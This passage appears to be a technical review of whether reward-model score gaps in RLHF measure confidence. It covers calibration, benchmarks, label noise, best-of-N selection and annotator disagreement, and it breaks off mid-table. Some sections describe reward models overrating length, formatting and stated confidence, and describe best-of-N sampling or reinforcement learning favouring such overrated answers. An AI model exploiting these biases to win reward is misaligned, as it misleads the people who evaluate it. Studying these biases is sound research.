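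The conditions favoured good calibration, because training was brief and the labels were noisy. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. Noise keeps gaps from growing without limit. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models trained on noisier labels had a lower calibration error on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. This is expected if the noise consists of flipped labels. When 10% of labels are flipped at random and the model can't identify them, its best gap is at most ln 9, or 2.2. With 30% flipped, it is at most 0.85. Smaller gaps reduce overconfidence, but the noise adds no information about which answers are better, so a low ECE is weak evidence that a model ranks answers accurately.

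In the Anthropic study, a prediction counts as right if it matches one crowdworker's choice. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, and the researchers left out ties and comparisons with the weakest available preference. This probably makes accuracy look higher than it would be across all comparisons. Suppose 88% of predictions with a gap of 2 are right on the remaining comparisons. If near-ties, on which people choose at random, made up a fifth of all comparisons with that gap, including them would lower accuracy to about 80%. Contested pairs may well have stayed in the data, because two people can disagree strongly. But one crowdworker's label doesn't reveal whether a pair is contested, so the plot can't show whether contested pairs get smaller gaps.

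Calibration was also worse among high-scoring answers. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contains fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. The similar scores don't count against the gap as a measure of confidence, since smaller gaps should go with lower accuracy. The lack of data is more serious, because reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers. The researchers responded by collecting new comparisons of answers from their latest language models about once a week and retraining the reward model on them.

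### Benchmarks with one correct answer

Most of the later evidence comes from benchmarks instead of new human choices. RewardBench is one of the oldest and most widely used. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the items cover chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and its pairs require finer distinctions than RewardBench's. It has easy, normal and hard versions, and the hard version in particular tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length.

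*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a few of the pairs. One RM-Bench prompt asks what F-centres in a crystal are. The chosen reply correctly says they are electrons trapped in anion vacancies, and the rejected reply is much the same but says cation vacancies. Another prompt asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. The chosen reply is a crafting guide, and the rejected one is a refusal. A RewardBench item asks for the smallest distance from the origin to a parabola, and the rejected solution expands a square incorrectly.

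In every pair, the benchmark's makers marked one answer as correct. The benchmarks can therefore test whether the gap tracks the chance of being right, but not whether it tracks the annotator share, because they don't record how many people would choose each answer. The two necklace replies could not be a benchmark pair, since neither is wrong.

*WildReward* offers the clearest numbers on such data. Its training differs from that of most reward models. Instead of comparisons, it uses what people wrote next in real conversations with chatbots. A language model sorted these follow-up messages into four levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), giving about 186,000 labelled answers. The reward model then learned the probability that an answer's label y exceeds each level, a method called ordinal regression. An answer's score is the expected label:

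$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

These scores lie between 1 and 4, so no gap can exceed 3, and the gaps aren't log-odds. The logistic function would turn a gap of 0.2 into a win probability of only 55%. The gaps therefore need Platt scaling just to put them on a sensible scale.

On the half of RM-Bench Normal not used for the fit, the ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for the reward model ArmoRM. The researchers also tried a cut-off of 0.2. About half of the predictions had a larger gap than that, and 87% of those were right. The paper does not specify which of its two models this was, but their overall accuracies on RM-Bench Normal are 77.0% and 78.4%, so the predictions with smaller gaps must have been right about 67% to 70% of the time.

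So the difference between large and small gaps is real and useful, but it isn't sharp. Using the figures for the larger model, 100 predictions would divide up like this:

| Gap | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 43.5 | 6.5 |
| Below 0.2 | 34.9 | 15.1 |

Three in ten of the errors have gaps above the cut-off. If the only information is whether a gap is above or below 0.2, the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones is about 0.63. (The exact size of the gap would probably do somewhat better.)

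The fitted map probably would not work on other benchmarks. On the human-preference part of PPE, the larger model gets only 62.5% right. If its gaps there are about as large as on RM-Bench Normal, the map would predict an average accuracy of about 78%, so the ECE would be at least 16%. The gaps might be smaller on PPE, which would lower the ECE, but *WildReward* reports calibration only for RM-Bench Normal.

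The result also doesn't carry over to Bradley-Terry models. The researchers credit the good calibration to ordinal regression, because it builds the score from probabilities and Bradley-Terry training doesn't. The comparison with ArmoRM doesn't settle how much the training method matters, because the two models also differ in their training data and the language models they started from. It is also unclear whether ArmoRM's gaps got their own Platt fit. If they didn't, much of its 8.81% error could come from the scale of the gaps, which fitting two numbers would correct.

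### Margins between verdict tokens

A language model can also judge a pair directly. It reads the question and both answers, and then writes "A" or "B" as its verdict. Zhu and colleagues measure the confidence of such a judge by how much more probable one verdict is than the other:

$$c = \left|\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\right|$$

This is also called a margin, and it is also a log-odds, but it is not a reward gap because the judge doesn't score each answer separately. For three answers A, B and C, the judge's margins between A and B and between B and C therefore need not sum to its margin between A and C, as reward gaps must. Swapping the order of two answers can also change the size of the judge's margin, whereas it only flips the sign of a reward gap.

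Accuracy rose with this margin for Qwen3-14B, the model CAMEL is built on. The researchers found the same overall trend each time they repeated the analysis with six other language models on three training datasets and two benchmarks. They then trained a judge and split its predictions at a margin of 5. The third benchmark in the table, JudgeBench, consists of difficult pairs labeled by objective correctness.

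| Benchmark | Share with margin of 5 or more | Errors among these | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

Larger margins go with far fewer errors on all three benchmarks, but the margins are poorly calibrated as probabilities. A margin of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% probability that the verdict is correct, so a calibrated judge would be wrong on at most 0.7% of the pairs in the "5 or more" group. The actual error rate is more than four times as high on RewardBench and more than thirty times as high on JudgeBench.

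The same margin also corresponds to different accuracy on different data. A prediction with a margin above 5 on JudgeBench is more likely to be wrong than one with a margin below 5 on RewardBench, so no single mapping from margins to probabilities could be right for both. Zhu and colleagues also found that margins became smaller overall after reinforcement learning, so a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next.

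### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

If small gaps go with more errors, a developer can accept the reward model's choice where the gap is large and pay for a better judge where it is small. *WildReward* suggests passing small-gap pairs to stronger language models, external tools or human experts, but leaves this for future work. Based on its table for a cut-off of 0.2, a judge that never made mistakes would raise accuracy from about 78% to 93.5% if used on the half of pairs with the smallest gaps, and to about 89% if used on a random half. Selecting pairs by gap therefore adds at most about four percentage points in this example, and the rest of the improvement comes from using a perfect judge on half the pairs.

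Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this with verdict margins. When the margin was below a threshold, the same model wrote a short reflection and then gave a new verdict. The error rates above imply that the quick verdicts alone were right about 92% of the time on RewardBench and 77% on RM-Bench. With the threshold set at 5, accuracy reached 94.2% on RewardBench and 84.9% on RM-Bench.

Reflecting on every pair added little more accuracy than reflecting only on pairs chosen by margin. It corrected 77 more verdicts than it made wrong on RewardBench and 1,233 more on RM-Bench, gains of roughly 2.5 and 10 percentage points. Choosing by margin achieved nearly all of this gain on RewardBench by reflecting on a third of the pairs, and about three quarters of it on RM-Bench by reflecting on 41%. On JudgeBench, gaining about three points required reflecting on 66% of the pairs, and raising the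 threshold to 7 slightly lowered accuracy.

This is good evidence that a margin can show where extra effort helps, at least when each pair has a correct answer. A better judge can do little to help with a contested pair, as Xu and colleagues argued.

### Using gaps to build training data

Developers also use reward models to produce training data, and treat a large gap as a sign of a clean label. *WildReward* trained a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning. The language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers. This pair had the largest gap of the 28 possible pairs. The language model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM scored the answers. The experiment shows that such pairs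 can be useful for training, but not that the size of the gap was the reason, because there was no comparison with pairs that had smaller gaps.

Another idea is to use gaps in place of human ratings of preference strength. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, began by having GPT-4 rate how much better the chosen answer was in part of Anthropic's dataset. Training with margins based on these ratings raised accuracy on the dataset's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. Since such ratings are costly, they then replaced them with the reward model's own gaps. At each training step they compute the average gap in the batch, chosen minus rejected, and subtract this average from every gap that falls below it:

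$$-\ln\sigma(\Delta - \mu) \quad \text{if } \Delta < \mu$$

Pairs with gaps at or above the average keep the ordinary loss.

In a batch with gaps of −1, 0.5, 1 and 3.5, the average gap is 1. If that average is treated as fixed, the upward pull on the pair with a gap of 0.5 rises from 0.38 to 0.62, and the pull on the pair with a gap of −1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The other two pairs are unaffected. Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, mostly by less than one percentage point. The smallest model had the largest gain, from 58.9% to 65.2%.

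However, this procedure does not estimate preference strength. Llama 2's developers gave the largest margins to pairs that people found very different, whereas Qin and colleagues give the same margin to all the pairs that the model scores most similarly or ranks the opposite way to the label. Their method would widen the small gap between the two necklace replies even if that gap reflected a weak preference. It would also push the model harder towards the label in the −1 example, even if that label were wrong. The gains in accuracy may come from stronger training on hard pairs, so they are not evidence that a gap measures how much better people find an answer.

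### Choosing which pairs to label

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to use them on the pairs that will improve the model most. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) choose pairs with large gaps, although pairs with small gaps, where the model's prediction is least certain, seem the more natural choice.

Their method works with DPO, which has no separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. In each round, they select the prompts about which the language model is most uncertain (measured by the entropy of its answers), generate two answers to each, and keep the pairs with the largest differences in implicit reward. GPT-4 then labels those pairs, with the aim of catching confident mistakes. In tests with language models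 of about a billion parameters, the method raised win rates by 1% to 6% on average.

Muldrew and colleagues justify the choice by how DPO learns. The update from each pair has a weight of 1 − σ(Δ) if the prediction is right and σ(Δ) if it is wrong, where Δ is the size of the gap. A confident mistake therefore has a weight close to 1. But confident mistakes should be rare if the gap is any good as a measure of confidence. For predictions that are right with probability a, the average weight is

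$$a\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) + (1-a)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

The average weight is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.09 at a gap of 3 with 95% accuracy. With 50% accuracy it is 0.5 whatever the gap, so large gaps have a higher average weight than a gap of 0 only where the model is wrong more than half the time. An update also depends on how the two answers differ. Still, the argument for large gaps is strongest when gaps are unreliable, and the paper itself cites early training, when the implicit rewards are often wrong. Its results do not support reading a large gap as confidence.

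Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, later retested this kind of selection on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and the GPT-5 family as judges to supply the labels. They found no consistent gain over choosing pairs at random, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did help in one fragile case, training Gemma-2B to be harmless. There, random choice sometimes led to a collapse in general ability, with average losses of 10 to 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges, while selection kept the losses below half a point. The method combines entropy with gaps, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

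*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) chooses pairs by epistemic uncertainty instead of by gap. Using uncertainty alone tended to pick redundant examples, so the method also favours a varied set of prompts. It reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 68% on two datasets of human preferences.

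## Large gaps on wrong predictions

Reading the gap as confidence assumes that the log-odds a model learned in training also hold on new inputs. Wrong predictions with large gaps are evidence against this assumption, but a few of them are weak evidence, since predictions with a 99% win probability should still be wrong about one time in a hundred. The number of wrong predictions has to be compared with the number of right predictions that have gaps of the same size.

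### The size of errors on RewardBench

Afsharrad and colleagues trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the other used the likelihood version of their ordinal loss, with thresholds symmetric around zero. They then measured the score gaps on the RewardBench pairs where each model scored the rejected answer higher.

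| | Plain Bradley-Terry | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 433 | 282 |
| Mean gap on errors | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest gap on an error | about 20 | about 2.5 |

A gap of 3.83 corresponds to a win probability of 98%, and a gap of 20 to 0.999999998, or odds of 485 million to 1. At a gap of 20, a calibrated model would get about one prediction in 485 million wrong, and RewardBench has only about 3,000 pairs. The plain model's win probabilities are therefore poorly calibrated on RewardBench, regardless of the ordinal model's results.

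The 87% drop in the mean gap from the plain model to the ordinal model may only reflect a difference in scale. Afsharrad and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the ordinal model errs only on ambiguous pairs, and with low confidence. But the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's rewards over eight epochs of training. If the plain model's gaps were 7.6 times as large as the ordinal model's on every pair, right or wrong, the difference in scale would explain the whole drop.

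Dividing each model's mean gap on errors by its mean gap on correct predictions would show whether the ordinal model's smaller gaps on errors come from a smaller score scale, but the paper reports gaps only for errors. The largest gap on an error is 5.2 times the mean for the plain model and 5.0 times the mean for the ordinal one, and these ratios don't depend on scale. Multiplying the ordinal model's gaps by 7.6 would give a mean of 3.8 and a maximum of 19, almost the same as the plain model's figures. A difference in scale could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement in severity, though these figures aren't enough to prove it. The 35% drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but it comes from a single training run of each model.

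If scale were the only problem, recalibration could solve it. Dividing the plain model's gaps by 7.6 would turn a gap of 20 into 2.6, or a win probability of 93%. Whether 93% would be accurate depends on how many correct predictions have gaps that large.

### Fitting thresholds after training

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a way to repair models after training. They froze three models trained with the older methods for using preference strength (margins, loss scaling and soft labels). They then fitted thresholds that turned each gap into one of HelpSteer2's seven labels, which run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to 3 (it is much better). They compared the results with those of the ordinal model, which learns its thresholds during training.

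| Model | Exact label, training pairs | Exact label, test pairs | Within one level, training pairs | Within one level, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss scaling | 27.2% | 10.9% | 69.3% | 37.1% |
| Margins | 29.2% | 16.1% | 77.8% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels | 14.7% | 12.9% | 51.6% | 47.8% |
| Ordinal | 60.2% | 29.7% | 95.7% | 72.5% |

Two of the three repaired models did worse on the 448 test pairs than picking one of the seven labels at random, which would be exactly right 14% of the time. The paper concludes that fitting thresholds afterwards can't recover what joint training learns.

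That conclusion is too strong for recalibration in general. The thresholds were fitted to gaps on the models' 8,677 training pairs. Models tend to give larger gaps to pairs they have seen, so these thresholds will probably be too far apart for new pairs. Recalibration normally uses held-out data for this reason. Loss scaling and margins did much worse on test pairs than on training pairs, which fits this explanation, but the soft-label model did about as poorly on both. The experiment also left out the plain Bradley-Terry model, which had the gap of 20, so it doesn't show whether thresholds could have fixed that model.

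### How surface features widen gaps

Errors are harder to repair when they come from features that reward models have wrongly learned to score highly. Suppose that, in the training data, correct answers beat incorrect but otherwise similar ones 75% of the time. The score gap that best fits these results for correctness alone is ln 3, or 1.10. Suppose also that longer answers, answers with headings and lists, and answers in a confident tone each won 80% of the time when nothing else differed. Each of these features then adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the gap in favor of the answer that has it.

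Now take a wrong answer that is longer, better formatted and more confident than the correct one. If the contributions simply add up, its lead is

$$3 \times 1.39 - 1.10 = 3.06$$

which is a win probability of 96% for the wrong answer. Each of the four weights may be accurate for the training data. The error comes from adding them on a pair of a kind that the training data rarely contained, so that the loss had little chance to correct the total.

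The three versions of RM-Bench test for this. On easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style (longer, with more formatting), on normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Xu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 46.6% on the hard pairs for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model, where guessing would give 50%. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM* (a different group from the one behind CAMEL), tested a later version of that model and four others:

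| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.4% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.6% | 44.9% |
| RM-Mistral | 88.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| GRM | 82.2% | 71.8% | 49.6% |
| BTRM | 90.7% | 71.0% | 37.1% |

The log-odds of these accuracies give a rough idea of how much style matters. For Skywork, they are 2.03 when the correct answer has the better style, 1.03 when style favors neither answer, and −0.10 when the correct answer has the worse style. Style therefore shifts the log-odds by 1.00 in one direction and 1.13 in the other, about as much as correctness does alone. Style matters more for RM-Mistral, where it shifts the log-odds by about 1.26 in either direction, compared with 0.76 for correctness.

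The pairs behind these errors are possible to judge. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict, is right on 78.9% of the hard pairs. Reward models can also exceed 50%, as one of Hong and colleagues' models reached 55.7%. But newer training methods don't reliably solve the problem. Of the 36 models for which Afsharrad and colleagues report RM-Bench results, 34 are below 50% on the hard pairs. The most extreme is a Llama model trained with soft labels, which is right on 90.2% of the easy pairs and 22.5% of the hard ones.

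Accuracy figures like these don't measure the gaps on wrong predictions, but they do bear on how well gaps can rank predictions. If a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 3 for style, it will give an easy pair a gap of 4 and be right, a normal pair a gap of 1 and be right, and a hard pair a gap of 2 and be wrong. The wrong prediction then ranks above one of the right ones, and no rescaling can change that. If a developer tests the gap only on data where the good answers are also longer and better formatted, style will widen the gaps on correct predictions, and the gap will look like a good measure of confidence.

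### Inflated scores for particular models' answers

The CHARM study also gives evidence on the size of such errors. Zhu and colleagues had the five reward models score answers from a range of language models to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. They then compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating in Chatbot Arena. Models with higher ratings generally got higher scores. But the reward models differed in how fairly they scored Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on preference data, which sometimes outscored much stronger models.

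This model's Elo rating was 1216, and that of GPT-4o-mini was 1272. The difference implies that people should prefer the Gemma model's answers

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1272-1216)/400}} = 42\%$$

of the time. CHARM compares this with the reward model's average win probability for the Gemma model by means of a "mismatch degree":

$$\mathrm{MD} = \frac{|\text{average win probability} - \text{expected rate}|}{\max(\text{expected rate},\ 1 - \text{expected rate})}$$

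Skywork's mismatch degree was 0.639, so its average win probability must have been 0.42 + 0.639 × 0.58, or 79%. The same calculation gives between 71% and 74% for FsfairX, RM-Mistral and GRM. BTRM was much closer to the expected rate, with a mismatch degree of 0.162.

If 42% is right, Skywork's ECE on these pairs is at least 0.37, because its average prediction is off by that much. The 42% is only an estimate, based on arena users' questions and votes rather than human judgements of the answers that Skywork scored. AlpacaEval's own judge, a language model, also rated the Gemma model higher, giving it a win rate of 72.4% against a common opponent, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the judge has the same bias as the reward models. But the Gemma model's answers may really be better on this type of question, in which case the reward models' error is smaller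 than it seems.

The mismatch also varied by subject. It was 0.322 for mathematics and reasoning but 0.894 for factual questions, so a single recalibration map could not correct both. If the expected rate is 42% in both categories, Skywork's average win probabilities were 61% and 94%, respectively.

Style seems to be part of the cause. In the pairs that Skywork labelled for the study, emojis appeared 357 times in preferred answers and 150 times in rejected ones. Bold text was also more common in the preferred answers. The average lengths differed by only about 5%.

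To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues shift the scores of all the Gemma model's answers by the same constant, chosen so that the average win probability matches the rate implied by Elo. They relabel the pairs with the shifted scores and train the reward model further on them. This reduced Skywork's mismatch degree from 0.639 to 0.03, but accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose only from 47.5% to 49.3%. In the relabelled data, emojis were less common in preferred answers (193) than in rejected ones (313). The constant lowers the scores of good and bad Gemma answers equally, so it corrects the average gap between two language models but doesn't identify which individual gaps were too large.

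Fine-tuning Skywork on more human data, from a public set of arena comparisons, did not help either. It left the mismatch degree at 0.459 and lowered average RM-Bench accuracy from 69.9% to 60.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such datasets contain too few comparisons involving the overrated model.

### Answers that state high confidence

The CHARM comparisons involve different answers, so people can disagree about which ones deserve the higher score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and attached a random score to the end of each copy, between 7 and 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other.

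Given two copies of an answer that stated different levels of confidence, ArmoRM and the implicit reward of a language model trained with DPO both consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when RewardBench marks the answer as rejected. Since the copies have the same content, the gap between their rewards doesn't reflect content. In another test, the chosen answer had a low confidence score and the rejected answer a high one. Both models then gave the rejected answer the higher reward much more often than they did without the confidence scores.

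Favouring the high-confidence copy is reasonable only when the answer is correct, because when the answer is wrong, the copy that admits doubt is more accurate. The experiment counts how often each model preferred each copy, so it doesn't measure how many points the confidence score adds.

Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training data generally lacks prompts asking for confidence scores, so these inputs are a good example of distribution shift. They took another reward model that had shown the same bias and fine-tuned it to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Afterwards it preferred the low-confidence copies of rejected answers, and its choices on ordinary RewardBench pairs hardly changed. So a reward model can learn to treat stated confidence properly if its training data includes the relevant comparisons. Before it was trained on them,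 the model still scored one copy higher than the other.

### What random label errors do to the gap

Random mistakes in the labels have a different effect from consistently overvalued features. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied random mistakes because people's choices between answers may be less stable than labels suggest. In a preliminary experiment, 50 crowdworkers chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they noticed 9% of the time.

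Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs. Some used DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and others used Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

The mean gap on the test pairs (chosen minus rejected) shrank steadily as the share of swapped labels grew. It halved with about 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed at first. For DeBERTa it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, and it stayed above 61% up to that level. It reached chance only when half the labels were swapped.

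This pattern is roughly what the log-odds predict. If a share p of people prefer an answer and a fraction s of labels are swapped, the share of labels in its favour becomes

$$q = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

With p = 0.9 and s = 0.3, q is 0.66, so the best gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The same answer still scores higher, as it does for any s below 0.5. A model that learned the log-odds perfectly would therefore be just as accurate with a much smaller gap.

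The formula also implies that swapping a quarter of the labels must at least halve the best gap, whatever the value of p. DeBERTa's gaps shrank by at least this much but Gemma's didn't, so Gemma's gaps can't have followed the log-odds closely at every noise level. They may have been too small with clean labels or too large with noisy ones.

The mean gap can thus show a decline in label quality that accuracy does not. Afsharrad and colleagues found that accuracy was similarly insensitive in their ordinal models. Replacing a quarter of the HelpSteer2 labels at random lowered average RewardBench accuracy only from 84.3% to 80.4%, and shifting every label by one level gave 84.6%.

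However, a developer who sees a mean gap of 0.8 can't tell whether the labels are noisy or the training was short without a similar model trained on clean labels for comparison. Wu also finds that the effect depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated the mean gap, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is surprising, since one would expect reversing the clearest examples to do more harm. If the result holds up, very different numbers of wrong labels can produce the same mean gap.

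Wu's results on individual predictions give more support to the gap as a measure of confidence. With clean labels, 39% of DeBERTa's test predictions were correct and had large gaps. With half the labels swapped, almost no predictions were correct with large gaps, but wrong predictions with large gaps were no more common than before. The model had learned nothing useful about people's preferences, and its gaps were correspondingly small. This suggests that large gaps on wrong predictions come mainly from patterns that a reward model has learned consistently, such as a preference for style, and not from random labelling errors.

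The gaps that remain under noise may still depend on surface features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, it was 0.15 because the scores were so close together, but the rank correlation was 0.39, so longer answers still tended to score higher, though by smaller margins.

### Picking the highest-scoring answer

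Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of many answers, and this makes overrated answers much more common than they are in a random sample. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give the probability that best-of-N sampling picks an answer y, assuming no ties:

$$P_{\text{BoN}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here F(y) is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula holds because the highest score is at most some value only if all N scores are. It is stated for the true reward, but it applies to any score used to pick the winner. Summing the formula over the highest-scoring fraction t of answers shows that the winner comes from that fraction with probability 1 − (1 − t)^N.

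Suppose that one answer in a hundred is wrong but so long, well formatted and confident that it outscores every sound answer:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

A low ECE would not reveal this problem. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one of these overrated answers. Even if the model gave the overrated answer a 99% win probability in each such pair and was always wrong, these pairs would add only about 0.02 to the ECE. Yet best-of-64 sampling would select one of these answers nearly half the time.

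Selection also exaggerates quality when the errors are less extreme. Let an answer's score be its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances v_q and v_e. An answer whose score is a distance L above average then has an expected true advantage of

$$L \cdot \frac{v_q}{v_q + v_e}$$

If quality and error both have variance 1, the best of 64 answers scores about 3.3 points above the average answer, but its expected advantage in quality is only about 1.7. The logistic function converts the 3.3-point lead to a probability of 96% and the 1.7-point lead to 84%. In this case, halving every gap would correct the average exaggeration for any N. Halving would not be enough if errors had a longer tail than quality, because error would then account for a larger share of larger leads.

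In Wu's study, a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from samples of up to 64. The winning score rose with the number of answers for every reward model, including one trained with half its labels swapped. But the clean reward model scored that model's picks no higher than random ones. The clean model is only a stand-in for human judgement and may have its own biases. The average winning score rises with the number of answers for any scoring rule that gives different answers different scores, so a rise is not evidence that the chosen answers are getting better.

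Too large an N can also lower the quality of real answers, as in earlier work that Pukdee and colleagues cite. Reinforcement learning can lower quality further because it changes the language model that writes the answers. A kind of answer that the reward model overrates can go from one in a hundred to the usual kind. The CHARM results are consistent with this. When Zhu and colleagues ranked 228 language models by their reward scores, small models trained with preference optimisation featured prominently.

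## Large gaps where people disagree

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, a developer has no correct answer to check the reward model's prediction against. A large gap on such a pair can also mislead readers into thinking that nearly everyone prefers the winning answer. Treating the gap as confidence assumes that a high win probability means little disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on two datasets for which they had every annotator's vote, and found that reward models favour one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where people agree.

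### Two datasets with every vote

For MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers to each prompt, chose one or called a tie, and marked each preference as significant or slight. According to *ResponseRank*, two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant subject and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 between the two answers' ratings as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. They also put back the pairs with high disagreement that the original release leaves out, which gave about 12,000 pairs.

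A pair counts as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of those preferences was significant. If two people slightly prefer one answer and two slightly prefer the other, the pair doesn't count. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are contested. Some of these are strongly contested, meaning that each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. They make up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

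Agreement was low overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. (The version used here penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

### Why annotators disagreed

The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair.

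| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The two necklace replies | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of hot pots as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | A request to act as a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained to someone who has just heard the term | 10% | 10% |
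| Safety | Advice on physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Arithmetic in garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Errors | A wrong algorithm that is hard to spot | 14% | 24% |

In the database example, one answer is written as an introduction from a server, and the other is just a command prompt ready for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. Refusals mattered far more in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies.

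Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in taste and perspective, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts play a part in over 75% of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. They also labelled only contested pairs, though answers often differ in length on agreed pairs too. The 38% figure for verbosity therefore measures how often length could explain a disagreement, not how often it did. The samples are also small, so the true share could easily be 28% or 48%.

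Some of the disagreement may be carelessness. *RE-PO* (2025), a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, divided MultiPref's 227 annotators into a reliable majority and a sizeable minority, whose votes it gave less weight. Language models trained this way did better on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. However, an annotator with a low weight may have been careless or may have had different preferences. The share of contested pairs doesn't distinguish these explanations either. If every prompt had one best answer and each annotator chose the wrong one 12% of the time, four annotators would still disagree on 40% of pairs, close to MultiPref's 39%.

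If the score gap is supposed to measure the share of annotators who prefer a response, a 75% share should produce a gap of 1.1 whether the other quarter were careless or like short answers. The cause of the disagreement does matter for what a developer should do next, since better annotators would remove errors from carelessness but not a real preference for short answers.

### Gaps on agreed, tied and contested pairs

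The researchers trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset. Some used the Bradley-Terry loss, and others used regression to predict the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. The researchers trained one version of each type on majority labels and another on every annotator's label as a separate example. They also tested two larger public models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref because both had already been trained on HelpSteer2 data.

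On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, the researchers measured the gap between each model's scores for the two answers, regardless of which answer people preferred. They counted a pair as agreed if nobody preferred the answer the majority rejected, and as a tie if the majority called it a tie.

| Model | Test data | Measure | Agreed pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | Win probability | 0.79 | 0.66 |
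| Bradley-Terry, all votes | MultiPref | Win probability | 0.67 | 0.58 |
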